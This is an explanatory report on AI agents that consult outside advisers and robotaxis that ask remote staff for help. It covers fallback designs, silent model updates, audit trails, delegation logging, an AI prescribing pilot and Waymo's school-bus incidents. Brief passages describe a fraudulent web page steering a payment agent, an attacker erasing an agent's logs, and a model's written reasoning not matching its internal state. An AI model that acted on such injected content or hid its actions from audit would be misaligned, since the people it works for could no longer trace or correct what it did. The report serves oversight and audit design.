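| Response | What the invoice agent does | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the invoice until the adviser is available again | Makes no decision without help | The delay may cost more than a mistake |
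| Fall back | Reads the contract with a small model on the firm's own computer | Work continues during any outage | More mistakes, perhaps without anyone noticing the change |
| Carry the capability forward | Always uses a strong model on the firm's own servers | An outage outside the firm changes nothing | High cost, and the model may be out of date |

It is often sensible for the invoice agent to stop and wait for help. With the earlier figures, help is worth $60 on each disputed surcharge and costs $5, so the agent should wait as long as the delay costs the firm less than $55. An automated car in moving traffic, or a medic with a bleeding patient, cannot stop and wait.

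A numerical comparison of the three appears in the work of Bychkov (2026), in *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems*. His example is a roadside computer that runs an AI model to support passing vehicles. A large cloud model is 96% accurate, a compressed local model is 87% accurate, and the service needs at least 85%. Each function of the service adds to a score between 0 and 1:

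contribution = weight × tolerance × longest acceptable recovery ÷ (longest acceptable recovery + actual recovery).

Tolerance is the share of the expected range of disturbances that a function survives. Accuracy has a weight of 0.6 and may take at most half a second to recover. The other functions contribute 0.4 in every design. If the service normally uses the cloud and takes 0.05 seconds to switch to the local model, its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.945.

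| Design | Score if only the link can fail | Score if accuracy can also suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Local only | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Cloud with local fallback | 0.945 | 0.945 |

The local design ranks first when a lost link is the only threat, because it uses no link. It ties with the cloud design for last place when the comparison includes faulty sensors or conditions the model was not trained for, because its accuracy is only two points above the minimum. Bychkov chose these numbers to illustrate the method and did not measure them. He argues that a ranking means little without a list of the disturbances it covers.

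The high score for the fallback design also depends on the cloud model being available to correct for accuracy problems whenever they occur, an assumption that would often fail in war. If the link is down when a problem occurs, the service has only the local model, with its margin of two points. Both can happen together, because an enemy who jams communications is likely to be doing other unexpected things too.

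A fallback also needs different permissions. A firm that lets the agent make payments of up to $5,000 when it has a strong adviser might limit it to $200 when it doesn't, and queue larger payments. The software has to notify the agent and the staff that the adviser is unavailable, or the weaker answers will look like the stronger ones. Missing data is a particular risk because a language model may invent it. Defense One reports that Anthropic raised this danger in its dispute with the Pentagon.

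Reachback was meant to send fewer people and less equipment forward, so carrying the capability forward partly reverses it. Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026) describes an attempt to do this in the Pacific. Bala Selvam, who became chief technical officer of the US special operations command there in early 2025, found that the military had mostly developed its data systems in places with excellent networks. The wider US command for the Indo-Pacific had its second-largest data centre 9,000 miles from its headquarters in Hawaii.

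Selvam first found out which tools people needed by taking their computers away. They worked from whiteboards, and he returned each tool only when someone found that the task required it. He and Amazon's cloud division then planned small computing clusters for battalions, instead of larger ones that each served a division of 20,000 or more. They hoped that small clusters would need less power and be harder to target. Their first design still assumed that most of the AI work would happen in the cloud and that the link would last until fighting began. Over the following months, they concluded that smaller models could do more of that work in the field. Selvam's written procedures also specify which tasks people do and which they leave to AI agents, so a unit that loses its agents at least knows which tasks it has to take over.

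Selvam and an Amazon sales executive gave this account at an Amazon conference, and neither reported results. The plan depends on small models being good enough.

### How good is the local model?

The strongest published case that they are comes from a company that sells them. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small open-weight OpenAI model that the company trained further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The paper compares this model, which runs on local hardware with no connection, with GPT-5, then among the best cloud models, on four sets of questions about infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

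In 12 comparisons with GPT-5 across three levels of reasoning effort, EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven. FitzGerald and colleagues describe this as parity, but a tie means only that the test could not distinguish the models. At medium effort, EdgeRunner made 32% more errors than GPT-5 on medical questions and 39% more on cyber questions. Both results count as ties because the sets were small, with 446 and 142 questions. At high effort, EdgeRunner clearly lost on the medical questions, with about 69% more errors. It also clearly won two comparisons on general knowledge, but made only about 5% fewer errors in them.

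The test also suited the local model. The company used its own AI pipeline to produce both the training material and three of the four question sets, though it removed close matches and had army officers check the questions. Another AI model graded the answers. The question sets are secret for security reasons, but US military staff can ask to audit them. The results do show that specialised training can bring a small model that fits on a laptop close to a much larger one on questions whose answers are in official manuals.

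GPT-5 is no longer near the frontier, so a unit in late 2026 cannot use the comparison to judge what it gives up when it loses the cloud. EdgeRunner also has a newer offline model, EdgeRunner-Camo, which was trained on Army data and which the company and the Army's AI centre announced in August 2026. According to the company's statement in Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*, the model reduces errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. The company does not name the comparison model in that statement, and 37% is the best of the six results.

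*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) notes that tasks requiring tool use remain much harder for models than fixed questions, and finds that the subject of a task can matter more than the size of the model. A local model that is adequate for vehicle maintenance may therefore be inadequate for supply planning, and a larger one might not help. *WARBENCH* (2026) has a test design closer to what a disconnected unit would need. It tests models on 136 military decision scenarios and withholds some of the information. It also repeats the scenarios for small models at three levels of numerical precision, because compressing a model to fit weak hardware can change its answers.

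### When the provider changes without notice

A provider can also replace the model behind a service without changing the service's name or address. The agent then consults a different model, even though the link still works and replies arrive on time.

Military units change too, but they hand over. Before Nappi's battalion took over reachback, its staff visited the battalion then doing the work, and in Helmand the outgoing and incoming staff worked side by side. Nappi learned during the Helmand handover that nobody used his Marines' products. After a handover, everybody at least knows that the people have changed. An agent gets no such notice unless the provider announces the update and somebody at the firm reads the announcement. The firm usually has as little say in this as in the provider's terms of use.

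An upgrade can make a particular job worse. Mittal and colleagues tried both GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, for classifying their Reddit posts. The newer model did worse on their sample, so they kept the older one. They could do this because they requested a dated version of each model. If they had used a general name that always led to the latest model, their results might have changed partway through the study.

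A silent change to the adviser's model also undermines the records a firm relies on for decisions. If help raised the agent's success rate to 92% last spring, that rate may not hold after the model changes. Tomašev and colleagues list signs that should make an agent reconsider its provider during a task, including an outage, a failed check on the work, falling performance and no reply at all. A changed model may show only falling performance, which the firm will miss unless someone is measuring it.

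A firm can measure an adviser's accuracy by sending it the same 50 questions every week and comparing its replies with known answers. An adviser that is right 92% of the time gets about four wrong, and one that is right 80% of the time gets about ten wrong. If the firm investigates whenever there are eight or more errors, and errors occur independently, it will catch a drop from 92% to 80% about 81% of the time in any one week and investigate needlessly in about 4% of weeks. A drop from 92% to 89% would usually go undetected, and detecting it quickly would take many more questions. The questions should also resemble real requests, including some that lack a necessary fact, because a new model may handle those differently even if its knowledge is the same.

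If the provider offers dated versions, the firm can stay on one until it has tested the next and choose when to switch, although providers eventually withdraw old versions. A model on the firm's own computers changes only when the firm replaces it, so it is a useful backup for a bad update as well as for a lost link. A second cloud provider is less useful as a backup if it resells the same model, because a bad update will affect both services.

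## Audit: reconstructing a decision made in several places

Suppose the invoice agent paid the $500 surcharge for express freight in March, and in June the firm's accountant notices that the firm had ordered standard delivery. To find out how the mistake happened, she has to piece the decision together from several sets of records. The agent runs on the firm's computers, another company runs the larger model that interpreted the contract, and the order is in a separate database.

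Those records form an audit trail if somebody who took no part in the decision can use them to reconstruct it. They have to answer six questions:

- Who asked for help? It may have been the agent or another agent working for it.
- What did the caller know at the time? The order may never have been in its context.
- Who replied, and in what words?
- Under whose authority did the caller act, and what were the limits?
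- What did the caller do with the reply? It may have followed the advice or ignored it.
- Which version of each system took part? The provider may have replaced its model since March.

The right repair depends on where the error occurred. If the agent sent the adviser the clause without the order, the firm should change what the agent sends. If the adviser had the order and still gave the wrong advice, the firm may need another adviser. If the agent ignored correct advice, a better adviser would not help.

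### What military records can show

Military units keep several kinds of record, and no single kind answers all six questions.

A staff that sends a question to analysts at home normally registers it as a request for information. The entry records the request's number, unit, wording, priority and deadline, and the office that has to answer. It is good evidence of who asked whom for what and how long the answer took, but it does not show whether anyone used the answer. For example, a register at Camp Leatherneck could have listed every request as answered on time while the officers there discarded the answers.

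Chat rooms leave a timestamped transcript, which shows what people wrote before they knew how events would turn out. Investigators of a 2010 airstrike in Afghanistan used such transcripts. Recorded video shows what was on an analyst's screen, though not what the analyst noticed. Neither captures a telephone call or a remark across a desk. Investigators can use these records only if someone saves them before the system deletes them.

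In an after-action report, a unit describes what it planned, what happened and what it would do differently. The report can include reasons that no log contains, but its writers rely on memory and may have a stake in the result, as the false praise from Helmand showed.

A formal investigation can bring all this material together. In the US Army, a commander appoints an investigating officer, who is normally senior to anyone whose conduct is in question. The officer takes statements, collects logs from the forward unit and the rear, and may make only findings that the greater weight of the evidence supports. It is the best military tool for explaining a single decision. But it usually begins only after someone notices harm, so it will miss a bad arrangement that has not yet caused any.

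Periodic reviews can find persistent problems. US law requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to report at least every two years on the combat support agencies, which include the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Logistics Agency. The report covers how ready and responsive each agency is to the forces it supports. It may reveal years of slow answers, but it won't show why one answer was wrong.

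Military investigators can also question the people involved to help fill gaps in the records. The accountant can't do this with the agent, because a language model normally has no memory of a finished task. If she asks why it paid in March, it will write a plausible explanation based on whatever text she gives it. An AI system's records therefore have to contain more than a military log.

### Traces and correlation identifiers

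Each system involved in the surcharge keeps its own log in its own format. Developers link the entries with correlation identifiers, labels that systems pass along with each request.

The usual method is a trace. When the agent starts work on the invoice, its software creates a random trace number. Each step gets its own number (a span number) and records the number of the step that caused it. If the fourth step calls the adviser and the adviser's server records the same trace number, the accountant can match the two entries and arrange all the steps as a tree. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for doing this.

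The tree has gaps wherever a system drops the number, which is most likely when a call passes to another company. For a call between agents under A2A, the firm should at least record the task number that the remote agent issues. The supplier's staff could then find the task in their own log.

Even a complete trace does not show who authorised a step. Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for cases where a known program makes a call with a valid credential, but nobody can connect the call to a task a person approved. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no credential because the former look legitimate. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their systems.

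### Why ordinary logs cannot settle who authorised what

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that better analysis of the logs cannot in general close this gap.

They distinguish an execution graph from an authority graph. The execution graph links each event to the events it caused, as a trace does. The authority graph links each delegation to any further delegations made under it. For example, it links the engineer's permission to the travel agent with the narrower permission that the travel agent gave the booking agent. An investigator also needs to know which event took place under which delegation, and ordinary logs don't record that.

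Suppose a buyer and a lawyer at the firm share one agent. The buyer asks it to check a supplier's surcharge, and the lawyer asks it to get an outside opinion on that supplier's contract. Of the two, only the lawyer is allowed to send contracts outside the firm. The agent uses its own login, so the log entries identify the agent but not the user. Its software starts a new trace for each batch of calls, regardless of which user they are for.

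| What the log shows | Trace | One possibility | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the contract | A | For the buyer | For the lawyer |
| Agent reads the order | B | For the lawyer | For the buyer |
| Agent sends the contract to an outside model | A | For the buyer | For the lawyer |
| Agent emails a question to the supplier | B | For the lawyer | For the lawyer |

The log is identical whether the agent broke the firm's rules for the buyer or did what the lawyer was entitled to ask. If two users each account for at least one entry, n entries can be divided between them in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 14 for these four entries and 1,048,574 for twenty.

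The general proof works the same way. Let E be the events, C the causal links between them, A the recorded details such as time and tool, and R the relation that assigns events to delegations. Logging is then a function

F(E, C, A, R) = (E, C, A),

which discards R. Take any log with at least two events and two delegations. Assign one set of events to the first delegation and the rest to the second, then do it again with a different set. The two versions of R differ, but F gives the same log for both, so no method that uses only the log can recover the true one.

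The proof is short because its premise, that the log has no information about delegation, nearly contains its conclusion. It rules out certainty, but the accountant may still be able to make a good guess. If the buyer was on holiday that day, the accountant can use the firm's calendar to work out whose request it was. The two-user example also no longer works once the log names the user. Mishra and Sharad use a harder case, in which the same agent receives two delegations, possibly from one person. If the buyer gave the agent two tasks and allowed it to contact the supplier for only one of them, her name on every entry would not show which task the email belonged to.

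### Recording authority at the time of the call

The remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts. Mishra and Sharad route every tool call through a gateway, a piece of software between the agent and its tools. The gateway numbers each delegation, links it to a verified user, and logs the number and the user. If it cannot identify the delegation, it records "unknown", so that an investigator can tell missing information from an action that nobody delegated.

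Numbering each delegation would be more complicated than numbering each session, but it would show when one permission came from another. Session numbers can't show this, and they may also split one task across several numbers, since an agent that retries a failed step may open a new session and several agents on the same task each have their own. In the Zurich flight example, the payment agent's delegation would include the number of the booking agent's delegation, which would include the number of the travel agent's. The accountant could follow these numbers from the $780 payment back to the engineer even if each agent had produced a separate trace.

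The minimal record has seven required fields. The table compares them with the six questions and lists what else a firm would need to answer each question properly. Several of these additions are optional fields in the same design or appear in Surapani and colleagues' list of what an agent's log should contain.

| Question | Required fields | What the firm should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Time, event number, agent's identity | Which running copy of the agent it was |
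| What did it know? | None | The context at that moment, or a link to a stored copy |
| Who replied? | Name of the tool | The provider, its task number and the text of the reply |
| Under whose authority? | User's identity, delegation number | The parent delegation, its limits, and the result of the permission check |
| What did it do? | Type of action, such as "read" or "share" | The outcome, the file or account affected, and any recipient |
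| Which versions? | None | Dated versions of the models, instructions and tool descriptions |

The two empty cells matter in the surcharge case. The required fields would record that the agent consulted an outside model and then paid on the buyer's authority, but not that the order was missing from the request, which was the cause. Mishra and Sharad leave out the text to protect its contents. Neither their design nor the list in Surapani and colleagues has a dedicated field for the model's version, so an unannounced change of model could go unrecorded.

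### How much the gateway helps

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to measure how badly investigators would do without delegation numbers. Between 60% and 80% of the simulated events had a trace number. The researchers compared three ways of grouping events into delegations: by trace, by closeness in time, and by a mixture of trace, time, user, agent and tool, which resembles how security teams work now.

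They measured recall, the share of a delegation's events that a method grouped correctly, and ambiguity, the number of groupings that fit the evidence. The table gives medians for two kinds of work.

| Method | Parallel searches: recall | Parallel searches: ambiguity | Repeated retries: recall | Repeated retries: ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Time | 100% | 169 | 100% | 130 |
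| Mixture | 100% | 1,543 | 100% | 1,107 |

Using traces produced a single answer that left out nearly everything, because one delegation typically spanned 35 unconnected pieces of work in the parallel searches and 55 in the retries. The other two methods had perfect recall, but recall doesn't fall when a method adds other people's events to the group, so a method that put every event in one group would also score 100%. A measure of wrongly included events would have made the comparison much more informative. The results for a third kind of work, with several cooperating agents, are hard to interpret because the main ambiguity figure, 10,856, is attributed to one method in the paper's text and to another in its table of results.

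The gateway gets a perfect score on both measures only because it records the answer that the other methods have to infer. The score also covers only the calls that pass through the gateway, which the simulation set at 80% of the total. The experiment is therefore evidence that the alternatives are poor, but it does not test whether a firm could route all its agents' calls through one point, which is likely to be the difficult part.

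The overhead seems low. In a small test with real tool calls and about 70,000 events, the gateway added 247 bytes to a 341-byte record and slowed 95% of calls by less than 0.3 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad expect both figures to rise in full-scale use. They work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log-analysis software, so they have a commercial interest in richer logs, though the proof does not depend on that interest.

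An employee could still avoid the gateway by using a tool that isn't connected to it. She could also split a suspicious job into pieces, for example by reading ten confidential documents under ten delegations and sharing them under an eleventh. No single delegation would look alarming, but a search of everything done in her name would reveal the pattern.

An attacker who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. One protection is a hash chain, in which each log entry includes a digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. The attacker could hide the change by recalculating all the later fingerprints, unless somebody outside the system holds a recent one for comparison.

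### Authority is not intent

A delegation number identifies the permission an agent used, but not what the person who granted it wanted. Suppose the fraudulent web page in the flight example had caused the payment agent to send $2,400 to a stranger. The gateway would correctly record the payment under the engineer's delegation. A manager who took that entry as proof that the engineer ordered the payment would blame the wrong person.

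Cryptographic signatures have the same limit. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key approved something from proof that a person understood and intended the particular result. Engineers can reliably prove approval, but nobody yet knows how to prove intent when a model turns a general request into specific actions, and stronger cryptography would not help. For an important payment, the practical answer is to record the person's own confirmation.

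### Records the firm cannot see

The accountant can obtain the agent's request to the adviser and the adviser's reply, but perhaps nothing in between. Tomašev and colleagues call this black-box monitoring, which is common when the provider is another company. The provider may have reason to withhold its internal steps, which can contain trade secrets or other customers' data. It may also have consulted another company that the firm has never heard of.

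For such chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each party check the one below it and pass a signed report upwards. The adviser's company would report on its own supplier, and the firm would rely on that report instead of inspecting the supplier. The firm then has to trust the adviser's company to check properly, though an outside body could certify that it does. They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove cryptographically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such a proof could show that the agreed model processed the contract, but not that its reading of the surcharge clause was sensible.

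A military investigator can often get records from both ends because both belong to the same armed forces. The firm needs a contract, agreed before anything goes wrong, that gives it access to the provider's records and sets how long the provider must keep them. If the provider deletes them after 30 days, the firm can't use them in June to investigate a payment made in March.

Full records are also a security risk, because a log of everything the agent read would put the supplier's prices and bank details, the buyer's messages and perhaps a password in one place where a thief could find them. Surapani and colleagues recommend encrypting sensitive fields and limiting who may read the log, for what purpose and for how long. They also mention keeping full histories for risky actions and summaries for the rest. The firm could keep the seven basic fields for every call and store the full text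 only for payments above a few hundred dollars. It would then be unable to explain some small mistakes, but that is acceptable.

The law does not settle the balance for most firms. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically so that others can trace what they did. But Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act requires this result but no particular design, and that it exempts many systems that do narrow procedural work. An agent that checks invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

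### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the firm may have stored it. The accountant might find the sentence "The contract allows express surcharges, so I will pay." Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written thoughts do not always match its internal state, so she can be confident that the model wrote this sentence but less confident that it explains why the model paid.

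She can test the explanation by rerunning the step with and without the adviser's reply in the agent's context. If the agent pays in 19 of 20 runs with the reply and in 4 of 20 without it, the reply very probably made payment more likely. If the agent pays almost every time either way, the advice made little difference, whatever reasons the agent gave. She needs many runs because a model can respond differently to the same text. She also needs the exact context and the same version of the model, and that version may no longer exist by June.

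### Checking a sample: the Utah prescribing pilot

Nobody can investigate every decision in this way, so organisations that use AI at scale check a sample. A prescribing pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 has an unusually clear plan for moving from full checks to partial ones. In the pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. It chooses from a pre-approved list, using photographs of the face and answers to set questions.

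According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. These later reviews are audits, so any error they find has already reached a patient.

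If a share p of prescriptions is wrong and the physicians check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 2% of prescriptions are wrong and the physicians check 50 a week. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the physicians have about a 64% chance of finding at least one error in any one week, and about 98% over four weeks. To reach 95% in a single week, they would have to check 149.

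One week without errors in a sample of 50 cannot rule out a true error rate of 5.8%, nearly three times the assumed 2%, because at that rate a sample of 50 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including one, and the physicians would have to check about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Restricting the system to mild acne and topical treatments protects against such rare errors better than any plausible weekly sample.

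The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error. If she misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one error in a sample of 50 falls from 64% to about 39%. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, but a physician and the system can agree and both be wrong. The company's chief medical adviser is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot, and it would be unwise to rely only on reviewers with an interest in good results.

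The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring, but allows it to share data with the state and with auditors the state has vetted. Outside auditors may receive individual patient records only after identifying details have been removed. They can count errors from these records, but an auditor who finds a dangerous prescription would need the company's help to warn the patient.

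In Utah's earlier pilot for prescription renewals, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary. A 10% sample grows with the number of prescriptions, whereas a fixed sample of 50 becomes a smaller share of them. Separate counts for each class also prevent good results with a common drug from hiding bad ones with a rare drug. The firm with the invoice agent could do the same, with separate samples for surcharges, refunds and changes of bank account.

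Finding some error is also much easier than finding a particular one. If the acne system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a week and physicians check 50, there is only a 5% chance that they check a given patient's wrong prescription. If she has a bad reaction, an investigator will need her photographs, her answers, the treatment the system chose and the version of the system that chose it. The company therefore has to keep those records for every patient, including the 95% whose prescriptions no physician checked.

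## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, are the best-documented case of deployed AI systems that consult people during a task. The companies log these exchanges, and federal investigators have published one that went wrong. Much of the other evidence comes from letters that seven companies wrote in early 2026 to Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who had asked how they use remote staff. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from a company with driverless trucks. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the US robotaxi market, sent a ten-page letter.

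### What happens when a car asks

Suppose a Waymo car finds traffic cones half-blocking its lane. According to Waymo's letter, the exchange goes roughly as follows:

1. The car's software sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently go on without help.
2. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free worker who has a certificate for that type of request.
3. The worker looks at the scene, then answers a question or suggests a path around the cones.
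4. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment, and follows it, delays it or rejects it.
5. The worker returns to a pool, and the next request may come from any other car.

The Phoenix television station ABC15 reports that the worker sees the scene through the car's cameras and sensors. An answer takes seconds on average. The car controls its own driving while it waits, and Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an answer arrives. In one of the company's examples, a car held back from taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

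Some requests are simple questions, such as whether a passenger is still in the car. A senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with crashes and the police. After a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, a remote worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The child had minor injuries.

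At other companies, the remote staff's role is closer to approval. May Mobility's staff can approve a choice that takes the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Motional's cars send a proposed plan, and the worker approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. In both cases, the car can still reject the plan if its sensors detect a danger.

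### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026 about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per worker. Roughly half the staff were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines.

Nobody watches the cars continuously. Some are parked or charging at any moment, and the rest ask for help only now and then, so each worker is not watching 43 cars at once. The ratio is also poor evidence that the cars rarely need help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. If each request took 30 seconds of a worker's time, they could answer about 1.4 million requests a week, or 3.5 for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. The staffing figure is therefore consistent with several answers per ride or with hardly any.

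The fleet has grown since then. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that the 2,895 vehicles under federal investigation in November made up nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet, which implies a total of roughly 3,900. By August the company was in 15 US cities, up from six in February, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). If 70 staff were still on duty, the ratio would now be about 56 vehicles per person. Waymo reportedly plans a fleet of 20,000, which would need about 470 people on duty at the February ratio. The company expects to need fewer because software improvements have reduced the number of requests per mile.

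The median one-way signal delay was about 150 milliseconds for the US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. A car at 35 mph travels about 5 feet in the extra tenth of a second. That could matter a great deal to someone steering the car remotely, but it matters much less to someone who needs several seconds to look at the scene and type an answer. The scene can change during those seconds wherever the worker is.

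### Advice or control?

Waymo argues that its remote staff advise the car and never drive it. They do not watch a car and wait to intervene, and they have no part in avoiding collisions. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme to check whether the work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. The audit included several days at one of Waymo's centres. Waymo reports that its practices conformed to an industry consortium's published best practice, but does not report that the audit measured how often the staff's answers are right.

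Koopman, who has about 30 years' experience in self-driving safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that being "in charge" of driving is not the same as doing all of it. A worker who tells a car what colour a traffic light is has done part of the driving, and he notes that a reported Waymo mishap involved this kind of help. Waymo told a Senate hearing that such help is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input. He suggests that a car that asks for help arguably drops for a few tens of seconds from Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver, to Level 2, which needs human supervision.

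The pedal is an imperfect comparison, because Waymo's car can check a suggested path against its own sensors as it drives and refuse it. The traffic light is a much better one, because if the car asks what colour the light is when its own software cannot tell, it has little to check the answer against, and the worker's answer largely determines what it does next. A military commander also keeps the decision when an analyst supplies the crucial fact, but can at least ask how sure the analyst is. In a 2024 explanation quoted by the car website The Autopian, Waymo itself says that remote staff "can influence the Waymo Driver's path".

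Koopman thinks the important question is whether the car and the remote worker are acceptably safe together. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas over their first 127 million driverless miles. Remote staff were part of the service, so the figure is a good sign about the combination, but it does not include dangerous and illegal manoeuvres that happen to hurt nobody.

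If everything else has failed, Tesla's staff may go beyond advice and drive a stopped robotaxi remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo's Event Response Team has a more limited tool, which it can use to prompt a stranded car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### A wrong answer in Austin

The best evidence of how a car responds to bad advice is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from 3 March. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and remain stopped.

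An empty Waymo car, travelling east, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. After stopping, the Waymo car asked its remote staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the right-hand eastbound lane before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

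The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its account does not explain why the worker answered "No". It does show that the car had stopped correctly and set off again after the wrong answer. The car's power to refuse bad advice did not prevent this. One likely reason is that a car's sensors do not detect a collision risk in passing a stop arm when the road is clear, even though a child may be about to step out.

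The question was also poorly designed. It combined two issues, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It was phrased as a question of fact, but a "No" served as permission for the car to go. A wrong "No" could have killed a student, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car by a minute. Waymo could reduce this risk by keeping the car stopped until a second worker also answered "No".

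When a worker makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certificate and requires retraining before they can return to live work. This is far more feedback than the Marines in California got from Helmand, but it corrects only the worker. If the wording of the question contributed to the error, the next worker will get the same question, and the first becomes what researchers call a moral crumple zone, a person who is blamed for a system they barely control.

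### The same mistake without a human

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle safety regulator, traces the problem to a software release in August 2025. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this between 25 September and 14 November. It corrected the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November and filed a recall in December.

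The incident on East Oltorf Street came eight weeks after that correction. The two failures could look identical on the bus's cameras, since in both the car stops and then sets off again. Investigators need the record of the question and answer to tell them apart. The repairs also differ, because changing how the car predicts traffic would not stop a worker from misreading a picture.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. In one of the Austin violations, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing. The NTSB is also investigating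 an incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, though a car can illegally pass a bus without being cited. NHTSA plans to determine what caused the incidents that occurred after the correction, which could show how many of them began with a wrong answer from a person.

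### What the companies would not disclose

The most important finding in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Markey on 31 March 2026, is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help a vehicle. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests was a trade secret and not material to how well its system performs.

How often the cars ask for help matters for safety. Suppose Waymo's staff get one answer in 1,000 wrong. The cars would then receive about 400 wrong answers a week at one request per ride, or about four at one request per 100 rides. Nobody outside the company can tell which request rate is closer to the real one, or whether one wrong answer in 1,000 is a reasonable guess.

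Markey had also asked for every crash or near-miss that remote help contributed to. Only Motional stated plainly that it had none. On 17 February, Waymo declined to share incident records in a letter that might become public. Two weeks later, the NTSB published the Austin exchange.

Tesla did not address the question in its reply of 26 March. By then, two of its robotaxis had crashed in Austin while remote staff were driving them. According to Electrek (2026), remote operators drove one up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph in July 2025 and the other into a construction barricade at 9 mph in January 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that both cars had a safety monitor at the wheel and no passengers. The details became public only in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash reports. A third crash under a remote operator followed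 in Houston.

The table summarises what the companies did disclose, in their letters and in later answers to Markey's office.

| Company | Where the remote staff are | What they can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest a choice or approve the vehicle's | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
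| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise, change the route, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Answer questions or suggest a path | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

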